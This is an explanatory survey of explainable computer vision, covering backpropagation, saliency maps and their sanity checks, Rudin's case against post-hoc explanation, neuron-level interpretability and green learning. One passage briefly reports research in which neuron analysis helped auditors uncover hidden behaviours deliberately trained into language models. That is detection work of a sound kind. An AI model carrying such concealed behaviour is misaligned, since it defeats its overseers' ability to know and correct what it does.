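# Alternatives to end-to-end deep learning for explainable computer vision

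## How vision networks learn and what could be made explainable

Computer vision is the field of extracting information from images by computer. Its most studied task is image classification, which means choosing the class that fits a photograph from a fixed list. Most current systems for this task are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In standard deep learning, a training procedure makes many passes through a set of labelled images and adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single measure of error in the final output.

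The resulting networks are accurate, but training leaves no readable record of what they learned or why they gave a photograph a particular label. This is a practical problem for anyone accountable for the results. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk systems. Some researchers build tools to explain finished networks, while others propose changing how vision systems learn. Judging the proposed changes requires some knowledge of how the standard method works and which parts of it are opaque.

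### From pixels to classes

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each pixel of a grey image holds a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore 3,072 numbers, and a classifier is a function that turns them into one score per class. A feature is any number that a system computes from all or part of an image and uses in later steps.

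Networks compute features in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. In the simplest kind of layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. This suits images badly because it ignores which pixels are neighbours, and a pattern learned in one corner has to be learned again everywhere else. A convolutional layer restricts each sum to a small patch and reuses the same weights, called a filter, at every position. For example, a three-by-three filter can have weights of −1, −2, −1 in its left column, zeros in the middle and 1, 2, 1 on the right. The weighted sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness and 400 on a patch whose right column is 100 units brighter than its left. Sliding this filter across an image gives a map of its vertical edges.

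Engineers designed that filter by hand decades ago. In a convolutional network, training finds the numbers in each filter, although Birchfield notes that the first-layer filters of trained networks often resemble such edge detectors. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier ones, so their features depend on larger and larger parts of the image.

A nonlinear step separates each weighted sum from the next. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without this step, adding layers would be useless, because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single weighted sum with the weights multiplied together.

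The main rival to convolution is the vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide. They turned each patch into a list of numbers with a trainable weighted sum, then added a second list that encodes the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The layers then apply attention, which computes a matching score for every pair of patches from their contents, scales each patch's scores to sum to one, and updates the patch with a mixture of the patches in those proportions. Unlike the weights of a convolutional filter, these proportions change from image to image. A transformer must also learn from data most of the two-dimensional layout of an image, which is built into convolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found their transformer a few percentage points less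 accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but level or ahead after training on 14 million or more.

The difference between the two designs matters less for explanation than it appears to. Both learn the same way, and the original vision transformers had between 86 million and 632 million weights.

### One training step, with numbers

A network with two layers of one weight each is enough to illustrate the learning procedure. The first layer takes the input x and computes h = max(0, w₁x), and the second computes the output y = w₂h. The error is E = ½(y − t)², where t is the target output given by the example's label. Let x = 2 and t = 3, and let the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.

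The forward pass computes the output. Here h = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and y = 1 × 1 = 1. The target is 3, so the error is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to this error by passing derivatives backwards through the layers. The derivative of E with respect to y is y − t = −2, so a slightly larger output would reduce the error. The derivative for the second weight, w₂, is −2 × h = −2. The derivative for the first weight, w₁, has to be passed back through the second. The derivative with respect to h is −2 × w₂ = −2, so the derivative for w₁ is −2 × x = −4.

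The update moves each weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and w₂ from 1 to 1.2. A new forward pass gives h = 1.8 and y = 2.16, and the error falls from 2 to about 0.35. Real training repeats this cycle on small random batches of images, updating all weights at once. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network by current standards, has 11,689,512 weights.

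The correction to w₁ contained the current value of w₂, and the correction to w₂ contained h, which depends on w₁. Neither weight moves towards a value of its own. Running the same training from the same two starting values, but swapped, makes this visible:

| | Start A: w₁, w₂ | Output | Start B: w₁, w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 0.9, 1.2 | 2.16 | 1.2, 0.9 | 2.16 |
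| After training settles | 1.107, 1.355 | 3.00 | 1.355, 1.107 | 3.00 |

Both runs solve the task perfectly, and so would any pair of positive weights whose product is 1.5. The value 1.107 depends on where training started and how the other weight changed during training, and it doesn't correspond to any fact about the task. The same freedom exists in large networks, where doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU unit and halving all those leading out of it leaves every output unchanged.

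Chance also affects what each unit learns to do. Birchfield trained a network with four hidden units to separate points on a ring from points in the disk inside it. When all weights started at zero, the four units stayed identical through 3,000 passes and accuracy stayed at 50%, the level of guessing. Small random starting weights raised accuracy to 100%, because they made the units slightly different at the start and training could then increase those differences. With only three units, five random starts gave accuracies ranging from 72.5% to 100%. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that training a linear model, which has a single weighted sum, can be proven to converge to a unique solution, while deep networks have no such guarantee.

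After training, researchers can sometimes discover what a filter responds to, as with the edge detectors, so the weights are not meaningless. But nobody assigned the filter that role, and finding it out takes a separate investigation.

### The learning, the model and the decision

People who ask for an explanation of a vision system may want different kinds of transparency. Transparency of learning means a person can say why training gave each part of the model its value. Transparency of the model means a person can say what each part of the trained model computes. Transparency of a decision means a person can follow how one input led to one output.

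Lipton's own division, the one most later authors cite, is slightly different. A model has "simulatability" if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and "decomposability" if each input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation. Both terms describe the model, whereas Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" only for the training algorithm. Later work uses this last term inconsistently. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) also applies it to the training process, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) apply it to the procedure that turns an input into an output. The difference matters because, on a loose reading of the newer usage, any network with published weights is algorithmically transparent. All of its arithmetic can be inspected, even though there is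 too much for a person to follow.

In the nearest-neighbour method, the learning and the decisions are very easy to explain, but the model is not. The method learns by storing all training images, and it gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. Anyone can follow a decision by looking at the stored image that determined it. The model, however, is just the collection of stored images. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that means some 47 million pixel values, none of which describes what makes a 3 a 3.

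*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists a test error of 5.0% for nearest neighbours on raw pixels. Replacing the last layer of LeNet-4, an early convolutional network, with nearest neighbours gives an error of 1.1%, the same as for the unaltered network. A user of this hybrid can still look at the stored digit behind a decision, but the digits are now compared by features that backpropagation produced. The learning has therefore become opaque, the model is no clearer, and only the last step of the decision can be inspected. Several of the modern proposals similarly trade transparency for accuracy.

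An obscure learning process can also produce a readable model. If a random search finds a short list of rules that classifies well, anyone can apply the rules without knowing why the search produced them.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

A post-hoc explanation describes a model's behaviour using a separate method applied after training. A system is interpretable by design (also called "intrinsic" or "ante-hoc") if its makers built or trained it under constraints meant to make its own computation readable. According to Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, the two usual ways to do this are changing the model's structure and adding penalties to the error that training reduces.

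In vision, the typical post-hoc explanation is a heatmap over the image. A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most alter the score of the predicted class. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does something similar with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. The difficulty is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Birchfield tested it by training a network to tell cats from cars after pasting a small white square into the top-left corner of every car image. The network learned to rely on the square, classifying 98.0% of marked test images correctly but only 63.0% of clean ones. On marked images, the heatmap peaked inside the corner region in 96% of cases for saliency and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, Grad-CAM still peaked there in 92% of cases, but saliency did so in only 56%. Two accepted methods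 thus produced different explanations of one network on the same images, and Birchfield could tell which served better only because the fault had been planted.

Post-hoc methods have the advantage of leaving the network's accuracy unchanged, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. Stefani and colleagues treat opacity as unavoidable in accurate vision networks, which therefore have to be explained after the fact. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, has argued against relying on black boxes with post-hoc explanations where the stakes are high.

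The border between the two approaches is not sharp. Parekh and colleagues train a classifier together with a second network that interprets it, so the explanation is not added after training, but the classifier itself is still not readable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) counts attention weights as intrinsic because the network computes them while producing its answer. But an attention weight gives only the proportion in which one layer mixed two patches, not what the rest of the network did with the mixture.

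The vocabulary is also unsettled. Parekh and colleagues note that many authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but they reserve "explainability" for logical or causal accounts. Stefani and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand a system's inner mechanics, and explainability as the set of methods that generate justifications. Innani and colleagues draw a similar distinction but use "transparency" for public documentation of how the developers built the system, how it performs on subgroups, and how it fails. Calling a vision system interpretable therefore tells readers little unless the paper specifies what a person can understand about it.

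### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from five public collections of labelled images. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's top-ranked class is correct.

| Test set | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
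| CIFAR-100 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-1k | larger web photographs | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | 50,000 |
| CUB-200-2011 | photographs of birds | 200 | 5,994 | 5,794 |

MNIST is easy because its digits are centred and uniform in size. LeCun and colleagues report that a classifier that computes just one weighted sum per class gets 88% right, and the convolutional network LeNet-5 reached about 99% in 1998. A new learning method that scores 98% on MNIST has met a minimum requirement, but the score is little evidence of how well it would work on photographs.

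The CIFAR sets are harder because objects vary in pose, colour and background. Krizhevsky reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that early convolutional networks reached 82% accuracy on the ten-class set, or 89% with artificially varied copies of the training images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and includes similar classes such as maple, oak and willow. By 2020 the largest vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94.55% on CIFAR-100, but it had first been trained on 303 million other images. Comparisons on these sets mean little unless both systems had access to the same outside data.

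ImageNet-1k is the standard benchmark for classifying realistic images. It comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the competition. The competition's lowest top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's first five choices, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. The labels of the official test images are not public, so researchers normally report results on the 50,000 validation images.

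Those labels have faults of their own. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes, although only one label counts as correct. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, the class "tiger cat" contains tigers, and the validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks. A ten-point gap between two methods on ImageNet is informative, but a one-point gap near the top of the scale may reflect little more than which method better reproduces the labels' quirks.

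According to Caltech, which distributes CUB-200-2011, each of the dataset's 11,788 images is labelled with the positions of 15 body parts and with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as particular belly colours. Researchers can therefore check whether a system uses the parts and attributes that a birdwatcher would name. Because the dataset has only about 30 training images per species, most researchers start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Caltech warns that the two collections share images, so some test images may also have been used for training, which can inflate the test results of both standard and interpretable systems.

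### What counts as a changed way of learning

The designer of a network chooses its objective, learning rule and architecture, the three components that *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* singles out. *Beyond the reducing valve* adds the training data. Replacing convolution with attention, collecting better images or attaching a heatmap to a finished network does not change the learning in a way that matters for explanation.

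Four kinds of change count as alternatives to end-to-end deep learning. First, designers can change the objective, for instance by giving each layer its own goal instead of using one error at the end. Second, they can keep a layered network but change the update rule. A local learning rule, for example, updates a layer using information available at that layer, without an error signal from the output. Third, they can use another kind of model, made of image statistics, logical rules or short programs. Fourth, they can keep backpropagation but constrain what it may learn. For example, they can require the system to base its decisions on prototypes, which are stored examples, or parts of them, that it compares with new images. They can also require decisions to pass through a concept bottleneck, a layer of named attributes such as "red belly".

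Many systems change only their upper part and build it on frozen features, which come from a previously trained network whose weights are now fixed. The new part may be clear, but the features underneath remain as opaque as standard deep learning made them. The four changes also aim at different kinds of transparency. A local rule may make it easier to explain why a weight has its value while still producing millions of unnamed weights. A concept bottleneck bases the last stage of a decision on named concepts, but only tests with people can establish whether this helps them understand the system better.

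## Explain the trained network or replace the way it learns

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the best-known argument against keeping opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Most of Rudin's examples come from criminal justice and medicine. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that reproduces most of the first model's predictions.
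2. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, nobody would need the first. People could use the readable one instead.
3. Any explanation that leaves the black box in place must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%.
4. People cannot trust an explanation that may be wrong, or the black box behind it. High-stakes decisions therefore call for models that are readable in themselves.

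Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The stronger rule has no effect where no interpretable model performs as well as the black box, but Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, even in vision.

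### Testing the four steps

The first step, which treats an explanation as a second model, covers only some explanations. Rudin offers this as the meaning of the term "in its most common form", but a saliency map consists of the derivatives of a class's score with respect to the pixels, not a second model. For a model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivatives are the weights w₁ and w₂, which explain it completely. In a deep network, the derivatives differ from image to image and hold only for small changes to one image. They are still exact, because backpropagation computes them from the network's own weights. Such an explanation can be true without copying the model, so the choice between a perfect copy and an unreliable one does not apply to it.

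Rudin separately objects that saliency maps leave out too much. In one example, the map for labeling a photograph a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for labeling the same photograph a transverse flute. The maps show where the evidence lies in the image but not what the network does with it. This is a stronger objection to saliency maps than the claim that explanations must be wrong.

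The second and third steps use agreement in output to measure faithfulness, but Rudin's own discussion of criminal risk scores undermines this. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model could match its predictions well using race alone, and would then give "because they are black" as the reason for a prediction that never used race. Two models can therefore agree almost perfectly even when one gives a false explanation of how the other works. A user can easily spot disagreement by running both models on the same case, so the serious risk is that they agree for different reasons.

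The fourth step assumes that an imperfect explanation is of no use. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) disputes this. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency masks than with the black-box system alone. The masks made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Rudin similarly concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the fault in a medical network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images.

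Hatherley and colleagues list several other experiments that suggest the opposite. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no content could produce about as much self-reported trust as real ones. Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made people more likely to follow the machine uncritically. The benefit evidently depends on the task and the users, so a claim that explanations help needs to be tested in the setting where people will use them.

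It also matters who supplies the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers companies that must justify their decisions to people with opposing interests. A single decision can have several equally defensible explanations, so the company can pick the one that suits it without outsiders being able to tell. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends refining such methods and validating them systematically. That is reasonable advice for a scientist examining a model in good faith, but it does little to protect someone challenging a decision. Rudin's conclusion is therefore most persuasive where the model's owner has something to hide, though the general premise that explanations must be wrong does not hold.

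### The sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They reasoned that a map cannot help anyone find faults in a trained network if an untrained one would produce the same map.

In the first check, the researchers erased what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the first. They recomputed the maps at each stage and measured how similar they were to the originals, for instance by comparing the order of the pixels by importance. The networks included Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images.

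In the second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, it cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

The maps from plain gradients (the derivatives described above) and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backpropagation gives cleaner maps by setting negative derivatives to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. In the first check, its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of a hand-designed edge detector, which involves no training. In the second check, they changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

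Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and a simpler relative, gave mixed results. Both multiply derivatives by pixel values. When the weights were random, the signs of the products no longer matched the originals, but the outline of the object remained visible. This is easiest to explain on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero. Multiplying them by any derivative still gives zero, so the map takes the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warned that even when a network was trained on shuffled labels, an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

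In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images had influenced these results. If an image contains only a digit, a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may too, so the method can't be judged by whether the two maps are similar. They therefore built tasks in which the region a correct map should highlight was known and differed from what an untrained network would highlight. In one task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first kind of object. A small convolutional network was about 77% accurate on this task. Its maps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph, while the maps from untrained networks highlighted both.

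The 2018 results therefore do not rule out Guided Backpropagation altogether. But for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, a user still cannot tell from the method's map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that passing the checks is too weak a requirement to show which methods are good. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on the network's weights, but a person may still be unable to learn from those maps how the network decides.

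### Taking a trained network apart

A more ambitious alternative to heatmaps is to find out what the parts of a network compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability identify the features inside a trained network and trace the connections through which some features produce others. They call a connected group of features a circuit. The early work, from about 2014 to 2020, was on image networks. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a car detector that combines the firing of wheel detectors below the body of a car with other visual evidence. These explanations describe the network itself rather than a second model trained to imitate it.

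Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks the progress of the underlying technology can be steered but not stopped. On that view, researchers have to learn to read the models that companies actually train, because they can't realistically wait for companies to adopt a more readable kind. His essay compares the goal to a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of faults. He expected interpretability to reach this goal within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

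The main obstacle was that many neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. A neuron here is a unit that computes one feature. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. A toy example with three concepts and two neurons shows how this could work:

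| Concept in the image | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Dog | −1 | 0 |

The first neuron gives the same value for cats and cars, so on its own it looks like a mixed cat-and-car detector. Together, the two neurons still distinguish cats, cars and dogs. A concept's score is the sum of the two neurons' values, each multiplied by the corresponding number in that concept's row, with a negative total replaced by zero. An image of a cat scores 1 for cat and 0 for car and dog.

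A sparse autoencoder automates the search for such patterns. As described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, it takes a list of activations x and computes the strength of each candidate feature as fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ). It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training sets the values of e, a, d and b, and rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. In the toy example, e and d are both the rows of the table, and a and b are zero.

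These formulas don't depend on language, so x can also come from an image network. But a sparse autoencoder is a second trained model, and it copies the first imperfectly. In the toy example, an image with both a cat and a car gives neuron values of 1 and 0. The scores are 0.5 for each animal or vehicle present, and the rebuilt values are 0.5 and 0, only half the true strength. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of such errors in large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Replacing the activations at one point in such a model with the rebuilt ones usually made it as poor as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, by this estimate. Rudin's objection to unfaithful second models therefore applies to sparse autoencoders.

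Some leading researchers also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy. Nanda, Smith and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they could measure practical progress.

### The return to single neurons

Several studies in 2026 suggested that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model could be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with a sparse autoencoder. If so, much of what the autoencoder does may be unnecessary.

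The study most directly relevant to vision, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, appeared in October. It revisited Inception v1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In the original network, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, but with architectural improvements that other engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly easy to interpret. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

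Cammarata also rejected the two famous examples. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. The other example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination, although researchers had thought it stored the car feature for later layers to recover.

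For language models, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The difference is due partly to better tools and partly to how a job is defined. Cammarata cautions that the share depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

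Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of this judgement with experiments on another open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activity by the functions they found. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, although some had several. The researchers then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. These descriptions are also approximations, but researchers can measure their errors. Given a description, a second AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting how strongly the neuron would activate on each word was harder. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the predicted values, they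 repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to a language model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. However, facts were usually spread over many neurons.

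This last point limits how much readable neurons can make a decision transparent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person may have to read thousands of labels to follow one answer. The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes sceptics of the wider claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

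The main evidence for vision is Cammarata's retrained Inception v1, because Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap experimented on language models. The language-model methods could be adapted to vision transformers, which contain similar neurons. However, a language model can output many thousands of words, whereas an ImageNet classifier can output only 1,000 class names. No class name matches a neuron that detects fur or a curved edge, so its contribution to the output would be harder to put into words. The Inception result also suggests a compromise missing from Rudin's choice between explaining and replacing. Cammarata kept backpropagation and a single final error, and changing the architecture was enough to make the neurons readable.

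### What would settle the dispute

Advocates of readable models need a model that is about as accurate as a standard network on the same images, with the same access to outside data. The model must also be readable at every step from the pixels to the output. The prototype networks that Rudin favours do not meet this second requirement if their features come from standard training.

Researchers who want to keep standard networks need descriptions that let people predict mistakes on untested images. The closest results so far come from language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. In a comparable test for vision, researchers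 would plant several faults like Birchfield's white square in both a standard network and a readable one. Separate teams who did not know the faults would then examine each system. The better approach would be the one whose team found more faults and predicted more of the resulting errors.

Such a test would not measure transparency of learning. Hatherley and colleagues note that the outcome of training can depend even on the order of the examples, which makes it practically impossible to predict a model's final state from its data. Cammarata has made a start by watching neurons develop during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". That history explains how the neuron acquired an odd-looking range of inputs, but not why its weights have their particular values. To explain those values, researchers would need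 a training procedure in which every number has a stated reason.

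## Green learning: features from image statistics, without backpropagation

C.-C. Jay Kuo's group at the University of Southern California developed green learning after several years of trying to explain how convolutional networks work. Engineers build a green-learning system in three stages, finishing each before starting the next. The first stage computes many features from images without using their labels, the second uses the labels to select and combine features, and the third assigns a class. The system has no neurons or backpropagation, and no single final error determines all of its parameters. The name refers to low energy use, but in *Green Learning*, Kuo and Madni (2022) also claim "logical transparency" for the approach because each stage has its own statistical basis.

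### Filters computed from patches

*PixelHop* (Chen and Kuo, 2019) describes the basic building block. The block starts with neighbourhood construction, which joins each pixel's value to those of its eight nearest neighbours. A grey image then has nine numbers at every position. Repeating the step would give 81 numbers and then 729, so each step needs compression.

The Saab transform ("subspace approximation via adjusted bias") computes features from image statistics without backpropagation. The "adjusted bias" is a constant that early versions added to keep all responses positive. One filter, the same for every dataset, gives each of the d numbers in a patch the weight 1/√d, so its response is proportional to the patch's mean. The other filters come from principal component analysis of the patches after subtracting each patch's mean. This standard statistical method finds the pattern along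 which the patches differ most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

For example, a patch of two by two pixels might have the values 4, 2 in both rows, so that the left column is brighter than the right. Because the patch has four pixels, every weight of the mean filter is ½.

| Filter | Weights (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Response to 4, 2, 4, 2 |
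|---|---|---|
| Mean | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 6 |
| Left minus right | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 2 |
| Top minus bottom | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 0 |
| Diagonal | ½, −½, −½, ½ | 0 |

The energy of a patch is the sum of its squared values, here 16 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 40. The squared responses also add up to 40 (36 + 4), so the transform has lost nothing. The two nonzero responses are enough to rebuild the patch: each left pixel is 6 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 4, and each right pixel is 6 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 2.

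The last three filters depend on the training data. Suppose the training patches are (4, 2, 4, 2), (2, 4, 2, 4), (4, 4, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 4, 4). The left-right filter gives 2, −2, 0 and 0, with an average square of 2. The top-bottom filter gives 0, 0, 1 and −1, with an average square of 0.5, and the diagonal filter gives zero for every patch. Principal component analysis ranks the left-right filter first, with 80% of the variation, and the top-bottom filter second, with 20%. An engineer can drop the diagonal filter without losing information about these patches.

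Saab filters have no starting values, unlike the weights of the two-weight network trained earlier. The same patches therefore always give the same filters, apart from an arbitrary choice of sign and some freedom when two patterns account for equal variation. Chen and Kuo found that about 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were enough to determine the filters in the first two steps, and about 2,500 in the last two. Forward-forward training, a local learning rule, also avoids backpropagation, but it still uses neurons and adjusts their weights over many passes.

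This method's weakness is that energy measures how much the pixels vary, not how well a pattern separates the classes. If two bird species differ only in a faint mark, the filter that detects the mark may have so little energy that the engineer drops it.

### Several hops

The system then applies the same block to its own output. First, pooling keeps only the largest response in each two-by-two group, which halves the width and height of each response map. The system then gathers neighbourhoods of these pooled values and computes a new set of Saab filters for them. Kuo's group calls each round a hop, a term from graph theory, because each one reaches pixels further from the starting point. Taking a maximum is not linear, so pooling keeps the hops from collapsing into a single weighted sum, as ReLU does for the layers of a neural network.

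*PixelHop++* (Chen, Rouhsedaghat and colleagues, 2020) made the later hops much smaller by giving each filter's response map its own small transform. There was little to gain from analysing the maps jointly, because after the first hop on CIFAR-10 the responses of different filters at the same position were almost uncorrelated (0.016 on average), whereas nearby responses of the same filter had a correlation of about 0.53. With 25 maps and five-by-five windows, a full joint transform needs 625 × 625 = 390,625 weights, while 25 separate transforms need 15,625 in total.

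The separate transforms also make the features easier to trace. Each map has exactly one parent in the previous hop, so the maps form a tree. Maps with little energy become end points, and the others go on to the next hop. In PixelHop++, three hops are enough for one feature to cover a whole 32-by-32-pixel image.

### Adding the labels

The second stage starts with the discriminant feature test, which scores each feature separately. In *Subspace Learning Machine (SLM)*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022) divide a feature's range into 16 equal bins and try each of the 15 boundaries as a threshold. They measure how mixed the classes are on each side of the threshold using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each class. They then average the two entropies, weighted by the number of images on each side.

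For example, four cats and four dogs have an entropy of 1 (with logarithms to base 2). A threshold that puts three cats and one dog on one side, and one cat and three dogs on the other, lowers the entropy to 0.81. A threshold that separates them perfectly lowers it to 0. Each feature's score is the lowest entropy that any threshold achieves, and the engineer keeps the features with the lowest scores. This method is easy to explain, but it can miss features that are useful only in combination. If an image shows a cat whenever two features have the same sign and a dog otherwise, each feature may score poorly on its own.

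The group therefore also creates new features by recombining old ones. Wang, Mishra and Kuo (2023), in *Enhancing Edge Intelligence with Highly Discriminant LNT Features*, introduced the least-squares normal transform, or LNT. It divides the classes into two groups and sets a target of 1 for images in one group and 0 for images in the other. It then finds the weighted sum of existing features that comes closest to these targets, as measured by the squared error. Ten classes allow 511 such divisions (Wang and colleagues count 512), and one formula gives the weights for all of them:

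A = TXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

Here X contains the features of all training images, T contains the targets, and each row of A holds the weights of one new feature. The method needs no repeated updates, and every new feature has a stated purpose. One feature separates the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, but most have less natural purposes, such as separating cats, ships and trucks from the other classes.

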